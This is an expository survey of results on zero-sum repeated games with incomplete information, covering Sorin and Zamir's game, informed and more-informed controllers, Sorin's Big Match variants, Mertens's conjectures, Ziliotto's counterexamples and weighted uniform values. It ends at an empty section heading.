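Sorin and Zamir (1985), in *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides*, study a game with two states, each with its own payoff matrix, in which the state never changes. Chance draws the state by one of two procedures, using the first with probability μ. The first procedure gives state 1 with probability r, and the second gives it with probability s. Player 2 learns only which procedure chance used, and Player 1 learns only the state. They then play the matrix game of that state at every stage and see each other's actions. Player 1 therefore knows the payoffs but does not know whether Player 2 initially gave state 1 probability r or s.

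Let u(p) be the value of the average matrix when state 1 has probability p. In Sorin and Zamir's example, u is positive only when p is between 3/8 and 5/8. The following payoffs have this property:

| | (T, L) | (T, R) | B against either column |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| **State 2** | −3 | 5 | 0 |

In the average matrix, T gives a payoff of 8p − 3 against L and 5 − 8p against R, so u(p) is the smaller of these two numbers if both are positive, and 0 otherwise. Its maximum is u(1/2) = 1. Now suppose a coin toss selects one of two procedures. One always gives state 1 and the other makes the two states equally likely, so state 1 has probability 3/4 overall.

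The minmax is 1/2. Player 2 can limit Player 1 to this amount by announcing the procedure at the start, which leaves a game with one secret. If the state is certainly 1, the value of that game is Cav u(1) = 0, and if the states are equally likely it is Cav u(1/2) = 1. In general, Sorin and Zamir show that

minmax = μ Cav u(r) + (1 − μ) Cav u(s),

which is also the uniform value of the game in which Player 1 learns the procedure too.

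The maxmin is 0, which Player 1 can guarantee by always playing B. To get more, Player 1 would have to reveal something that brings the overall probability of state 1 below 5/8. Suppose Player 1 sends a message that is ρ times as likely in state 1 as in state 2. The message changes the overall odds on state 1 from 3:1 to 3ρ:1, so the overall probability of state 1 is below 5/8 only if ρ < 5/9. A Player 2 who knows that the states were equally likely at the start then has odds of ρ:1 on state 1, or a probability below 5/14. This is less than 3/8, so this Player 2 plays L, which makes T unprofitable. A Player 2 who knows that the state is 1 plays R, and T gives Player 1 −3. No message gives Player 1 a positive payoff against both.

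The same reasoning gives the general formula. Let r′ and s′ be the probabilities of state 1 under the two procedures after a message from Player 1, and let p′ be the overall probability. By revealing information about the procedure, Player 2 can move p′ to points between r′ and s′. Player 1 therefore gets the value at p′ of the largest convex function below u on that interval. The maxmin is the highest average of these values over all ways of sending messages.

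The following strategy shows what Player 1 is missing. Player 1 draws the message "low" with probability 1 in state 2 and 1/3 in state 1, then plays T forever after "low" and B forever otherwise. After "low", the two states are equally likely overall. If Player 2 ignores this procedure, T earns 1 per stage after "low", which has probability 1/2, so Player 1 earns 1/2 on average. If Player 2 instead plays R when the state is certainly 1 and L otherwise, the same strategy earns −5/6.

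The game would have the uniform value 1/2 if both players learned the procedure, and also if neither did, since Cav u(3/4) = 1/2. It has no uniform value when only Player 2 learns the procedure. Mathematically, this is the game with correlated secrets on both sides, so a limit value still exists. Sorin and Zamir prove that for some choices of μ and r, with s = 1, this limit value lies strictly between the maxmin and the minmax. They conclude that "complete information" has to cover the state of the world, which includes the players' beliefs, as well as the state of nature, which here is the payoff matrix.

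### A more informed controller

At the end of the paper on informed controllers, Renault conjectured that Player 1 might not need to know the state, as long as Player 1 was better informed about it than Player 2. Gensbittel and colleagues proved a stronger version of this. Let x_n be Player 1's belief about the state at stage n, and let y_n be Player 2's second-order belief, a probability distribution over the possible values of x_n. They make three assumptions.

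- **A1: Player 1's belief is the more accurate.** At every stage and for all strategies, the law of the state given both players' histories is the same as its law given Player 1's history alone.
- **A2: Player 1 can compute y_n.** Player 1 can do this at the start, and can keep doing it as long as each mixed action depends on the initial signal only through x_1 and y_1. They call strategies of this kind reduced.
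- **A3: Player 1 controls the second-order belief.** If Player 1 uses a reduced strategy, the law of y_2 does not depend on Player 2's strategy.

Every game that satisfies A1 to A3 has a uniform value. A2 and A3 concern only the first two stages, but they apply to every allowed initial distribution, so one can use them again at each later stage.

An informed controller in Renault's sense satisfies all three. Player 1's belief x_n is then always certainty about the true state, so Player 2's belief about x_n is just a belief about the state. The new assumptions also cover a game in which both players see all actions and a public report, Player 1 receives an extra private report, and Player 2's action does not affect the state or either report. Player 1 may never be certain of the state in this game. After action i, a private report s and a public report w, Player 1's new belief gives each state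 k′ a probability proportional to

Σ_k x_n(k) q̂(k, i)(k′, s, w),

where q̂ is the joint law of the next state and the two reports. Player 2's strategy does not appear in this formula. A1 has this consequence in general, which is why Player 1 can always update x_n without knowing how Player 2 plays.

Reduced strategies rule out accidental correlation between Player 1's actions and Player 2's signal. Suppose each player receives a meaningless signal, a or b for Player 1 and α or β for Player 2. The pairs (a, α) and (b, β) each have probability 1/6, and the other two pairs each have probability 1/3. The state is known to be k1. It stays there if Player 1 plays T, and moves to k1 or k2 with equal probability if Player 1 plays B. If Player 1 plays T after a and B after b, then Player 2 assigns probability 1/3 to Player 1 being certain of k1 after seeing α, and probability 2/3 after seeing β.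 Player 1 has not seen Player 2's signal, so Player 1 cannot compute y_2. But Player 1 could have tossed a private coin instead of using the signal, and Gensbittel and colleagues prove that Player 1 loses nothing by using only reduced strategies.

### Computing a belief about beliefs

Gensbittel and colleagues illustrate second-order beliefs with two states, k1 and k2, a public signal u1 or u2, and a private signal s1, s2 or s3 that only Player 1 sees. Player 1 is certain of k1 after s1, considers both states equally likely after s2, and is certain of k2 after s3. The table gives the probability of each pair of signals, in twelfths, under two initial distributions.

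| | Player 1's probability of k1 | u1, first distribution | u2, first distribution | u1, second distribution | u2, second distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **s2** | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **s3** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Under the first distribution, u1 and u2 each have probability 1/2. Dividing each entry in a column by the column's total, 6, gives Player 2's second-order belief. After u1, Player 2 thinks that Player 1's probability of k1 is 1 with probability 2/3, 1/2 with probability 1/6, and 0 with probability 1/6. After u2, Player 2 thinks that this probability is 1/2 or 0, each with probability 1/2. Averaging these values gives Player 2's ordinary belief about the state, which puts probability 3/4 on k1 after u1 and 1/4 after u2.

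The second distribution leads to the same first-order beliefs. Player 2's probability of k1 is again 3/4 or 1/4, with probability 1/2 each, and Player 1's is 1, 1/2 or 0, with probability 1/3 each. Only the second-order beliefs differ. For example, after u2, Player 2 now believes that Player 1's probability of k1 is 1, 1/2 or 0 with probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

This difference changes the value of a one-stage game with these payoffs:

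| | L in k1 | R in k1 | L in k2 | R in k2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **B** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Player 1 should play B after s1 or s2 and T after s3, since the other action never gives a higher payoff against either column. L then always gives a payoff of 1, while R gives 2, 1 or 1/2 after s1, s2 or s3. After u1, L is better for Player 2 under both distributions. After u2, R is better, with an expected payoff of 3/4 under the first distribution and 5/6 under the second. The two values are therefore 7/8 and 11/12.

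Renault had suggested using the pair of the players' beliefs about the state as the state of the auxiliary game. The example rules this out, because the distributions of both players' beliefs are the same in the two cases but the values differ.

### Why the second-order belief is enough

Player 1's belief about the state can take the place of the state. Player 1 always knows this belief, even when uncertain about the state, and the expected payoff of a stage depends on the state only through the belief.

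Suppose that, in the hiding game with a fixed state and equal odds, Player 1 only receives a report on the state that is correct with probability 4/5. Player 1's probability of state 1 is then 4/5 or 1/5. Player 1 knows this probability, so it can serve as the state of a new game in which Player 1 is fully informed. When it is 4/5, (T, L) pays 4/5 and (B, R) pays 1/5. The one-stage value is 2/5, compared with 1/4 if Player 1 knows nothing about the original state and 1/2 if Player 1 knows it. If Player 1 plays T only after a report of state 1, Player 2 learns from seeing T that Player 1's probability is 4/5. Player 2 still gives state 2 a probability of 1/5, but Player 1 has no more information to reveal.

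Gensbittel and colleagues prove that the value of every finite game depends only on the distribution of Player 2's second-order belief, so higher-order beliefs are not needed. Suppose first that Player 2 chooses actions using only y_1. Since Player 1 knows y_1 by A2, Player 1's expected payoff from any plan depends on the initial signal only through x_1 and y_1, so a best reply needs nothing else from that signal. Conversely, suppose that Player 1 uses only x_1 and y_1. By A1, Player 2's signal gives no information about the state beyond what it gives about x_1, so it matters only through y_1. Each player can therefore ignore the rest of the initial signals without loss.

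### Reusing Renault's theorem

The auxiliary game works as before, except that its state is Player 2's second-order belief z, and an action of Player 1 is a rule a that assigns a mixed action to every belief x that Player 1 might hold. Against a mixed action b of Player 2, the payoff is

G(z, a, b) = Σ_x z(x) g(x, a(x), b),

where g(x, ·, ·) is the payoff averaged over the states according to x.

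Even with two states, Player 1 can hold infinitely many beliefs, so Renault's theorem for games with finitely many states does not apply directly. But his seven conditions H1 to H7 do not involve K, and they hold here in the form described earlier, with slightly weaker continuity and compactness requirements. H1 follows from A3. H7 holds because Player 1 can combine several rules into one that produces the average of their joint distributions of beliefs and actions.

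H5 requires every value function to change slowly with z. When K was finite, Player 1 could use the same strategy from two nearby positions, because it specified what to do in every state. That argument fails here, because a strategy for a Player 1 who is sure to hold the belief 1/2 need not specify sensible play at the beliefs 0.49 and 0.51. Gensbittel and colleagues instead have Player 1 imitate a player with a nearby belief. A Player 1 whose belief is 0.49 or 0.51 plays as if it were 1/2, which changes the expected payoff by at most 0.02. In general, one rearranges the weight of z into z′ by moving it the smallest average distance, as in the Wasserstein distance. A Player 1 with a belief x′ under z′ draws one of the beliefs x whose weight went to x′, and plays as a Player 1 with the belief x would. The expected payoff changes by at most the distance between z and z′, however long the game,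 so every value function is 1-Lipschitz.

By Renault's general theorem, the auxiliary game then has a uniform value, which Player 1 can guarantee with a Markov strategy. To use this strategy in the original game, Player 1 updates x_n and y_n after each stage and plays the mixed action that the strategy's rule for y_n assigns to x_n. Player 2 again plays in separate blocks, which works because, under A3, earlier blocks do not affect the distribution of later second-order beliefs. Both players guarantee inf_n sup_m v_{m,n}, so this is the uniform value.

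### A single player who cannot see the state

If Player 2 has only one action and receives no information, A1 to A3 hold automatically, and the game reduces to a problem with a single decision maker who receives only signals about the state. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite problem of this kind has a uniform value, which is a special case of the theorem on more informed controllers. However, no algorithm can compute the value in every such problem.

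For example, suppose a state switches between 1 and 2 with probability 1/8 after each stage. At each stage, the player can guess the state, for a payoff of 1 if the guess is right, or look at it, for a payoff of 0. The player does not see the payoffs. After a look, the probability that a guess is right is 7/8 at the next stage, then 25/32, and it keeps falling towards 1/2. A player who never looks earns 1/2 per stage. The best plan is to repeatedly look once and then guess five times, which earns about 0.607 per stage. This plan does not depend on the length of the problem, so it achieves the uniform value.

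The second-order belief is what an outsider who knows the player's plan but sees nothing would believe about the player's belief. One stage after a look, the outsider thinks that the player's probability of state 1 is 7/8 or 1/8, each with probability 1/2 if the states were equally likely at the start. So the state of the auxiliary game, as in Player 1's problem in the previous section, is a lottery over beliefs that changes deterministically once the player has chosen a plan.

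### When nobody controls the state

Under A3, Player 2's actions cannot affect what Player 2 learns about Player 1. Suppose instead that Player 2 sees Player 1's last action only after playing L. Player 2 can then choose whether to learn from a revealing action. If Player 1 does not see Player 2's actions, Player 1 cannot tell whether Player 2 has learned from it.

Some of these games still have a uniform value if neither player affects the state. Neyman (2008), in *Existence of Optimal Strategies in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, studies such games, where the state follows a Markov chain and only Player 1 learns it before each stage. He proves that a value exists and that both players have optimal strategies, whether the players see each other's actions or receive more general signals, provided that Player 1 has a non-revealing strategy. Gensbittel and colleagues describe his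 result as covering any signals about the actions, and note that their own theorem does not include it because Player 1 does not control what Player 2 learns.

The condition holds whenever the signals depend only on the actions, since Player 1 can then ignore the state. It can fail if the signals also depend on the state. For example, if the state is fixed and Player 2 sees the payoff, Player 1 cannot hide whether the state is one where every payoff is 0 or one where every payoff is 1.

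Neyman's proofs reduce these games to Aumann and Maschler's games with a fixed secret. The reduction works because the chain's recurrence class is the only lasting secret, and no action can change it. Player 1 can decide at the start how much to reveal about the class and then use strategies that reveal nothing more about it, whatever Player 2 does. Player 1 therefore does not need to track Player 2's belief.

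A player who controls the state often needs to know what the opponent has observed. In Renault's example with value 1/3, Player 1 plays B after each T, giving up that stage's payoff to make the information revealed by T useless to Player 2. If Player 2 saw the T only sometimes, Player 1 would not know when playing B was necessary.

Player 1's lack of control over the state also helps to explain why Player 1 has an exactly optimal strategy in Neyman's games. Playing a poor approximation in the early stages loses some payoff but cannot worsen the state for later stages. Player 1 can therefore use better and better approximations in longer and longer blocks, as Player 2 does in Renault's proof, as long as none of them reveals more about the recurrence class.

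In Sorin and Zamir's game nobody controls the state either, but Player 2 begins with private information about it. Player 1 can avoid revealing anything further, but still does not know which of the two beliefs Player 2 started with, and T is profitable against only one of them.

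## What goes wrong when the uninformed player can also affect the state?

In Sorin and Zamir's game, Player 1 lacks information that Player 2 has. Renault's theorem can also fail when Player 1 knows the state and everything Player 2 has learned, so that HA′ holds, but Player 2's actions influence the state, which violates HB′. If both players see the state, the uniform value still exists by Mertens and Neyman's theorem. If only Player 1 sees it, Player 2 may be unable to guarantee the limit value, and some games have no limit value.

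### A Big Match with a secret table

In 1984 Sorin studied games with two payoff tables and two actions for each player. Chance picks a table at the start, tells only Player 1, and never changes it. Both players see all actions. As in the ordinary Big Match, the first T ends the match, and the payoff of that stage repeats forever. One game of this kind is the following, where table 1 has probability p:

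| | L in table 1 | R in table 1 | L in table 2 | R in table 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 forever | 0 forever | 0 forever | 0 forever |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 knows the table and sees whatever Player 2 sees, so HA′ holds. HB′ fails because, when Player 1 plays T in table 1, Player 2's column decides whether the match ends at 1 or at 0.

In table 2, Player 1 should always play B, since T always gives a payoff of 0. In table 1, only T against L gives a positive payoff, which Player 1 then receives at every later stage too. Player 2 would like to play R in table 1 and L in table 2, but doesn't know which table it is. In a one-stage game, Player 1 plays T in table 1 and B in table 2, which gives an expected payoff of p against L and 1 − p against R. The one-stage value is therefore min(p, 1 − p).

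For long games, Sorin treats the n stages as a stretch of time from 0 to 1. Let r(x) be the rate at which Player 1 plays T at time x if the table is 1. At that moment Player 2 loses p(1 − x)r(x) by playing L, because a successful T pays 1 for the rest of the game, and 1 − p by playing R. Early successes are worth more than late ones, so Player 1 should play T as fast as possible. But once the loss from L exceeds the loss from R, Player 2 plays R and any extra speed is wasted. The best rate makes the two equal:

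r(x) = (1 − p)/(p(1 − x)).

At this rate, Player 1 has certainly played T in table 1 by the time x* = 1 − e^(−p/(1−p)). Until then Player 1 earns 1 − p per unit of time. If the match is still on after x*, Player 2 knows that the table is 2 and plays L at no cost. The limit value is therefore

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−p/(1−p))).

For p = 1/2, the limit value is (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 0.316. The values for one, two and three stages are 1/2, 3/8 and 13/36. As Sorin notes, the limit value in these games can be a transcendental function of p, which is impossible in a finite game whose state both players see.

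When p = 1/2, Player 2's optimal strategy is to play L with probability 1/(e(1 − x)) at time x. This probability starts at about 0.37 and reaches 1 at time x* = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632. In table 1, Player 1 gets 1/e against this strategy from playing T at any time before x*, because waiting makes L more likely but leaves less time to collect. Player 2's strategy only works if Player 2 knows when the game will end.

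### Who can manage without knowing the length

Player 1 can guarantee the limit value without knowing the length. For p = 1/2, Player 1 can draw a target s between 1/e and 1 with density 1/s. If the table is 1, Player 1 then uses a strategy of Blackwell and Ferguson's type, adjusted so that the match almost surely ends if Player 2 plays L more often than s, and so that the payoff at the end is at least about s on average. Suppose Player 2 plays L at a steady frequency f above 1/e. The match ends for every target below f, so table 1 yields at least

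∫ s · (1/s) ds = f − 1/e,

where s runs from 1/e to f. Table 2 yields 1 − f. Together they come to 1 − 1/e, and since each table has probability 1/2, the expected payoff is at least 0.316. If f is below 1/e, table 2 alone yields enough. Player 2 could also change the frequency over time. Sorin proves that the maxmin equals the limit value against every strategy of Player 2, and for every pair of tables in this class.

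Player 2 cannot do the same. Take any strategy of Player 2, and let q_t be the probability that Player 2 plays L at stage t while Player 1 keeps playing B. A Player 1 who knows this strategy can wait for a stage m at which q_m is within ε of the supremum of all the q_t. At that stage Player 1 plays T if the table is 1, and otherwise plays B forever. From then on, the expected payoff at each stage t is

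p q_m + (1 − p)(1 − q_t) ≥ p q_t + (1 − p)(1 − q_t) − ε ≥ min(p, 1 − p) − ε.

The wait has no effect on the long-run average. Player 2 can hold Player 1 to min(p, 1 − p) by always playing the same column, so this is the minmax. Sorin proves that the minmax equals the one-stage value in every game of the class. At p = 1/2, the maxmin is therefore 0.316 and the minmax is 0.5, so the game has no uniform value.

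Renault's block argument fails here because an early mistake by Player 2 is permanent. Suppose p = 1/2 and Player 2 repeats the optimal strategy for n stages in one block after another. Late in each block, Player 2 plays L with certainty. In table 1, Player 1 can play T at that point in the first block and collect 1 at every stage of all later blocks. In table 2, Player 1 plays B and collects 1 whenever Player 2 plays R, which is in a share 1 − 2/e ≈ 0.26 of the stages. Player 1's long-run average is about (1 + 0.26)/2 = 0.63, so the block strategy is worse for Player 2 than tossing a coin.

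By the lemma behind the block strategy, Player 2 can hold the payoff over the next n stages to v_{m,n}, whatever Player 2 did in the first m stages. The proof uses H1, the assumption that the law of the next state does not depend on Player 2's action. The first m stages do not count toward v_{m,n}, so in this game Player 2 can play R in all of them. Player 1 then gains nothing from those stages, and v_{m,n} equals v_n. But this requires Player 2 to play R throughout, and if the stages belong to an earlier block that also counts, Player 2 has to play L in some of them to keep the payoff in table 2 from getting too high. Renault's formula gives 0.316 in this game, and only Player 1 can guarantee that value.

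### When Player 2 decides the end

Sorin (1985), in *"Big Match" with Lack of Information on One Side (Part II)*, turned to games in which Player 2's action L ends the match. Mathematically they are quite different. The following game is an example:

| | L in table 1 | R in table 1 | L in table 2 | R in table 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 forever | 1 | 0 forever | 0 |
| **B** | 0 forever | 0 | 1 forever | 0 |

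If neither player knew the table, the value would be u(p) = p(1 − p), since the expected payoff is p when T meets R and 1 − p when B meets L. Sorin proves that in these games the maxmin and the limit value are both Cav u(p). Here u is concave, so both are p(1 − p), or 1/4 for p = 1/2. A Player 2 who knows Player 1's strategy can hold Player 1 to this amount by playing R until the belief about the table has almost stopped changing, then playing optimally for that belief.

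A Player 2 who does not know Player 1's strategy cannot compute this belief. In Aumann and Maschler's game, Player 2 can instead track the average payoff in each state and correct any excess later. Here Player 2 can play L only once and cannot correct it afterwards. Sorin shows that in games like this one, Player 2 does best to draw a threshold at random and end the match when Player 1's frequency of T passes it. For p = 1/2, the threshold exceeds x with probability 1/(ex) for every x between 1/e and 1. In table 1, a Player 1 who plays T with frequency x collects x as long as the match lasts, which averages about 1/e for every such x. In table 2, Player 1 starts with B and slowly raises the frequency of T until Player 2 plays L, which yields 1 − 2/e on average. The overall expectation is again (1 − 1/e)/2, or 0.316. By Sorin's formula, Player 2 cannot guarantee less, so the minmax is 0.316.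 The maxmin is 1/4, so this game has no uniform value either.

### Mertens's conjectures

In both games the limit value exists, and Player 1 can guarantee it. Mertens expected this to hold generally. In work that he presented at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1986, he made two conjectures about zero-sum repeated games with finitely many states, actions and signals:

- The limit value always exists.
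- If Player 1 is more informed than Player 2, meaning that Player 1 observes whatever Player 2 observes, then Player 1 can guarantee the limit value.

Sorin's games are consistent with both conjectures, because the second concerns only what Player 1 can guarantee and so allows the minmax to be higher than the limit value. Sorin and Zamir's game is also consistent with both. Player 1 cannot guarantee the limit value there, but he is not more informed than Player 2, so the second conjecture does not apply.

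In a 2016 paper, Ziliotto disproved both conjectures with a single game. Both players see all actions and the same signals, so they always hold the same belief about the state, and each is trivially "more informed" than the other. They can also deduce the payoffs, and only one player's action matters at each stage.

### A value that keeps oscillating

The seven states consist of two groups and two absorbing states. In the 0-group the payoff is 0 and only Player 1's action matters. In the 1-group the payoff is 1 and only Player 2's action matters. The player in charge can wait or quit. Quitting moves the play to the other group, which that player prefers, unless the current state is the group's one dangerous state. In that case quitting fails and the current payoff repeats forever. The players know the current group but not whether the state is the dangerous one.

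Player 1 can reduce the risk of a failed quit by waiting. The risk starts at 1, because Player 1 always enters the 0-group in its dangerous state. Each stage of waiting produces one of two public signals with equal probability. The good signal halves the risk, and the bad signal resets it to 1. A run of n good signals lowers the risk to 2^(−n) and takes 2^(n+1) − 2 stages on average. Lowering the risk to 1/1,024 therefore takes 2,046 stages on average, with a payoff of 0 at each.

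Player 2 faces the same problem in the 1-group, except that the risk falls by a factor of 4, and only after every second good signal. Player 1 can therefore choose among the risks 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, while Player 2 can choose only among 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. Both need about 2/r stages to reach a risk r.

Now let the game be discounted with a small λ. A player who quits at risk r gives up a share r of the remaining game through failure, and a share of about 2λ/r through waiting. The total loss

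r + 2λ/r

is smallest at r = √(2λ), where it is 2√(2λ). If r is twice or half as large as this, the loss is 2.5√(2λ).

Let ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 be the losses of the two players on each visit to their group. Starting in the 1-group, a share ℓ_2 of the game's weight goes to payoff 1. The play then reaches the 0-group, where a share ℓ_1 of what is left goes to payoff 0, and the rest returns to the starting point. So the value satisfies

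v = ℓ_2 + (1 − ℓ_2)(1 − ℓ_1)v,

which gives v ≈ ℓ_2/(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2) when both losses are small.

If λ = 1/512, the ideal risk is 1/16, and both players can choose it. Their losses are equal, and the approximate value is 1/2. If λ = 1/2,048, the ideal risk is 1/32. Player 1 can choose it, but the closest risks available to Player 2 are 1/16 and 1/64. The ratio of Player 1's loss to Player 2's is then 2 to 2.5, and the approximate value is 2.5/4.5 = 5/9. The pattern repeats each time λ is divided by 16. Ziliotto proves that v_λ tends to 1/2 along λ = 2^(−4m−1) and to 5/9 along λ = 2^(−4m−3), so v_λ has no limit as λ tends to 0.

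The oscillation does not fade, because more patient players take smaller risks, but each risk available to Player 2 is still 4 times the next smaller one. When there are finitely many states and both players see them, Bewley and Kohlberg's power series rules out such oscillation. Ziliotto's game has only seven states, but the players can hold infinitely many beliefs about them, and patient players reach beliefs that impatient ones never do.

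To show that v_n can diverge too, Ziliotto spaced the risks further apart. Player 1 can only choose powers of 2^(−r), and Player 2 only powers of 2^(−2r). The discounted values then tend to 1/2 along one sequence of λ and to

(2^r + 2^(−r))/(2^r + 2^(−r) + 2)

along another. For r = 5 this second limit is about 0.94. If r is large enough, v_λ stays almost constant over such long ranges of λ that v_n has time to follow it, so v_n oscillates as well.

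In his paper on informed controllers, published in 2012, Renault remarked that no finite game without a limit value was known. Ziliotto has since found such games. In one version, only one player sees the state, so one player's knowledge of the state does not guarantee a limit value either.

Renault's tutorial presents the same mechanism in a game where both players see the state but have infinitely many actions. In the state with payoff 0, Player 1 chooses a number α. Play then moves to the state with payoff 1 with probability α, and the payoff stays at 0 forever with probability α². In the state with payoff 1, Player 2 chooses β in the same way and risks a payoff of 1 forever. Moving takes about 1/α stages and fails with probability about α, so the ideal choice is √λ. Player 2 can choose any number from 0 to 1/2, but Player 1 can choose only 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. When √λ is one of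 Player 1's numbers, the value is close to 1/2. When √λ is half of one of them and twice the next, the value is at most about 4/9. Mertens and Neyman's theorem does not apply because it requires finitely many actions.

### Where the conjectures hold

In Ziliotto's game, payoffs accrue while a player waits, so waiting lowers that player's total payoff by an amount that depends on λ. In a recursive game, every payoff is 0 until play reaches an absorbing state, so waiting does not lower the long-run payoff. *Recursive games* proves that both of Mertens's conjectures hold for finite recursive games in which Player 1 is more informed, even if both players affect the state. If the players have the same information, the uniform value exists.

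In the simplest case, both players see the state, and from every position some game of at most n_0 stages has a value of at least M > 0 for Player 1. Player 1 plays optimally in that game and stops at a stage drawn uniformly from its length. The expected payoff at that stage equals the game's average payoff, which is at least its value. Since the payoff is 0 until absorption and never above 1, play has been absorbed by then with probability at least M. Player 1 then repeats the procedure from the current position. If M = 0.1, the probability that play has not been absorbed after 50 rounds is at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The first round secures the value of the initial game, and each later round adds something positive on average, so Player 1 gets nearly that value in every long enough game. The paper extends the result to a more informed Player 1 using Gensbittel and colleagues' work on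 second-order beliefs.

The conjectures also hold if play can be absorbed at most once and the private information never changes. *Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information* (Ziliotto, 2021) studies games with one non-absorbing position, where each player learns a private parameter at the start and both players' actions can cause absorption. It proves that the limit value always exists, and that Player 1 can guarantee it if only Player 1 has private information. The theorem covers Sorin's two games and allows any finite number of tables and actions, and any cell can be absorbing.

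The proof replaces the beliefs by points on a finite grid. At each stage, Ziliotto rounds the belief at random so that it stays the same on average. On a grid of tenths, for example, 0.53 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.7 and 0.6 with probability 0.3. This gives a game with finitely many visible states, whose payoffs and transitions are regular enough for a known theorem to guarantee a limit value. The rounding errors can build up over a long game, but Ziliotto bounds them by a small multiple of the total distance that the beliefs travel. As in Aumann and Maschler's game, the squared movements have a bounded sum, but the movements themselves can add up to order √n over n stages. He therefore proves that each player has a nearly optimal strategy that keeps the total distance bounded, however long the game.

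Most of these steps do not use the fact that the game is absorbing, and Ziliotto conjectures that Mertens's two statements hold in a much larger class of games. In these games, the state has two components. Both players always see the first. The second may be hidden, but it never returns to a value it has left. The class includes ordinary stochastic games, where nothing is hidden, and Aumann and Maschler's games, where the hidden component never changes. It excludes the seven-state counterexample, where the hidden component switches repeatedly between dangerous and safe.

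The condition is not necessary for a uniform value to exist. In Renault's example with value 1/3, the state moves back and forth between k1 and k2 unseen by Player 2, yet the uniform value exists because Player 1 controls the state. If the new conjecture is true, a game can have a uniform value either because one player controls the hidden part of the state or because that part cannot go back.

### Hidden states that the players keep losing track of

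A third approach works for games in which the hidden state keeps changing and both players influence it. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which both players see all actions and a common signal, as in Ziliotto's counterexample. It adapts the Doeblin condition, a classical condition under which the influence of a Markov chain's starting state fades over time.

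A hidden stochastic game satisfies the Doeblin condition if, for every ε > 0, there are a number of stages m and a probability δ > 0 with the following property. For any strategies of the two players, there is a belief b such that, from every initial belief, the players' belief after m stages is within ε of b with probability at least δ. The belief b may depend on the strategies but not on the initial belief.

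One of their examples has two states, k1 and k2, and a signal that appears with probability 1/2 at every stage, whatever the state. When it appears, the next state is always k1. Any initial belief therefore has probability 1/2 of becoming certainty of k1 after one stage.

Every game that satisfies the condition has a uniform value that does not depend on the initial belief. If one can compute m and δ for each ε, an algorithm can approximate the value to any accuracy, although no algorithm can compute it exactly in all such games.

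The proof again replaces beliefs by points on a finite grid. The Doeblin condition keeps the rounding errors small by repeatedly bringing the beliefs in the true and rounded games close together. Over m stages, both beliefs end up near b, and so near each other, with probability at least δ². After enough blocks of m stages, this has almost certainly happened at least once. With δ = 1/2, 17 blocks bring the probability of failure below 1%. The players can then use the same strategies in both games for a much longer period with almost the same payoffs. The rounded game has finitely many visible states, so it has a uniform value by Mertens and Neyman's theorem. As the grid becomes finer, these values converge to the uniform value of the original game.

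Ziliotto's counterexample violates the condition because it has two absorbing states. Players who start out certain that play has ended at 0 will never hold beliefs similar to those of players who start out certain that it has ended at 1.

Chatterjee and colleagues also show that a slightly weaker condition does not guarantee a uniform value. They call a game weakly ergodic if any two initial beliefs lead to nearly the same belief after every long enough history of actions and signals that is possible under both. Ziliotto's game has this property once an extra signal announces the current group, which the players know anyway, yet it has no uniform value. It is weakly ergodic because, whatever the players believed at first, a bad signal or a successful quit reveals the exact state, and a long run of good signals makes them nearly certain that quitting is safe. Initial beliefs that place the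 play in different groups or absorbing states do stay far apart, but they never produce the same signals, so weak ergodicity does not compare them.

The Doeblin condition applies only when both players have the same information. It therefore doesn't cover Sorin's games, where Player 1 has private information, or any game in which an informed Player 1 shares control of a recurring hidden state with Player 2.

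## Does the value depend on how stages are weighted, and how fast is it approached?

The strategies that guarantee the uniform value are nearly optimal for all long averages and for all small λ. A player may instead care only about stages 5,001 to 6,000, or give stages weights that first rise and then fall. In games with an informed controller, the value is close to v* for every weighting that changes little from stage to stage, and for each ε > 0 each player has one strategy that is ε-optimal for all such weightings.

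### Weightings that change slowly

Let θ = (θ_1, θ_2, …) be a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. Renault and Venel (2018), in *A distance for probability spaces, and long-term values in Markov Decision Processes*, measure how irregular it is by

I(θ) = Σ_{t≥1} |θ_{t+1} − θ_t|.

If the weights never increase, the changes add up to the first weight, so I(θ) is 1/n for the n-stage average and λ for the discounted payoff. For an n-stage average that starts later in the game, I(θ) is 2/n, because the weights rise by 1/n and later fall by 1/n.

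Making each weight small does not guarantee that the weighted payoff is close to the ordinary average. Suppose the players have no choices and the payoffs are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Putting weight 1/n on each of the first n even stages gives a payoff of 1, while the ordinary average tends to 1/2. Each weight tends to 0 as n grows, but I(θ) equals 2 for every n.

Renault and Venel prove that every game with an informed controller has a general uniform value. A number v* is the general uniform value if, for every ε > 0, there are an α > 0 and a strategy for each player such that, under every stage weighting θ with I(θ) ≤ α, Player 1's strategy guarantees at least v* − ε and Player 2's strategy keeps the payoff at or below v* + ε.

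A general uniform value is a stronger condition than a uniform value. In the Big Match, Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy with M = 99 secures 0.49 in every game of at least 9,900 stages. But if Player 2 plays R for a million stages and then switches to L, Player 1 plays T with a probability of only about 10^(−12) at each of the next 10,000 stages, and so earns almost nothing there. Averaging over just those 10,000 stages gives weights with total variation I(θ) = 0.0002. Some problems have a uniform value but no general uniform value. In the earlier example where runs of k ones alternate with runs of k zeros, the uniform value is 1/2, but the average over a run of n ones is 1.

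In the two-state example with value 1/3, Player 1's optimal strategy earns 1/3 + (1/6)(−1/2)^(t−1) at stage t, whatever Player 2 does. The shortfalls at the even stages add up to 1/9, and no single weight exceeds I(θ), so Player 1 secures at least 1/3 − I(θ)/9. For Player 2, summing the score equation with the weights θ and rearranging gives a sum in which each score is multiplied by the change in weight from the previous stage. Since the scores lie between −1/3 and 2/3, Player 2 concedes at most 1/3 + I(θ)/2.

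### One strategy for all of them

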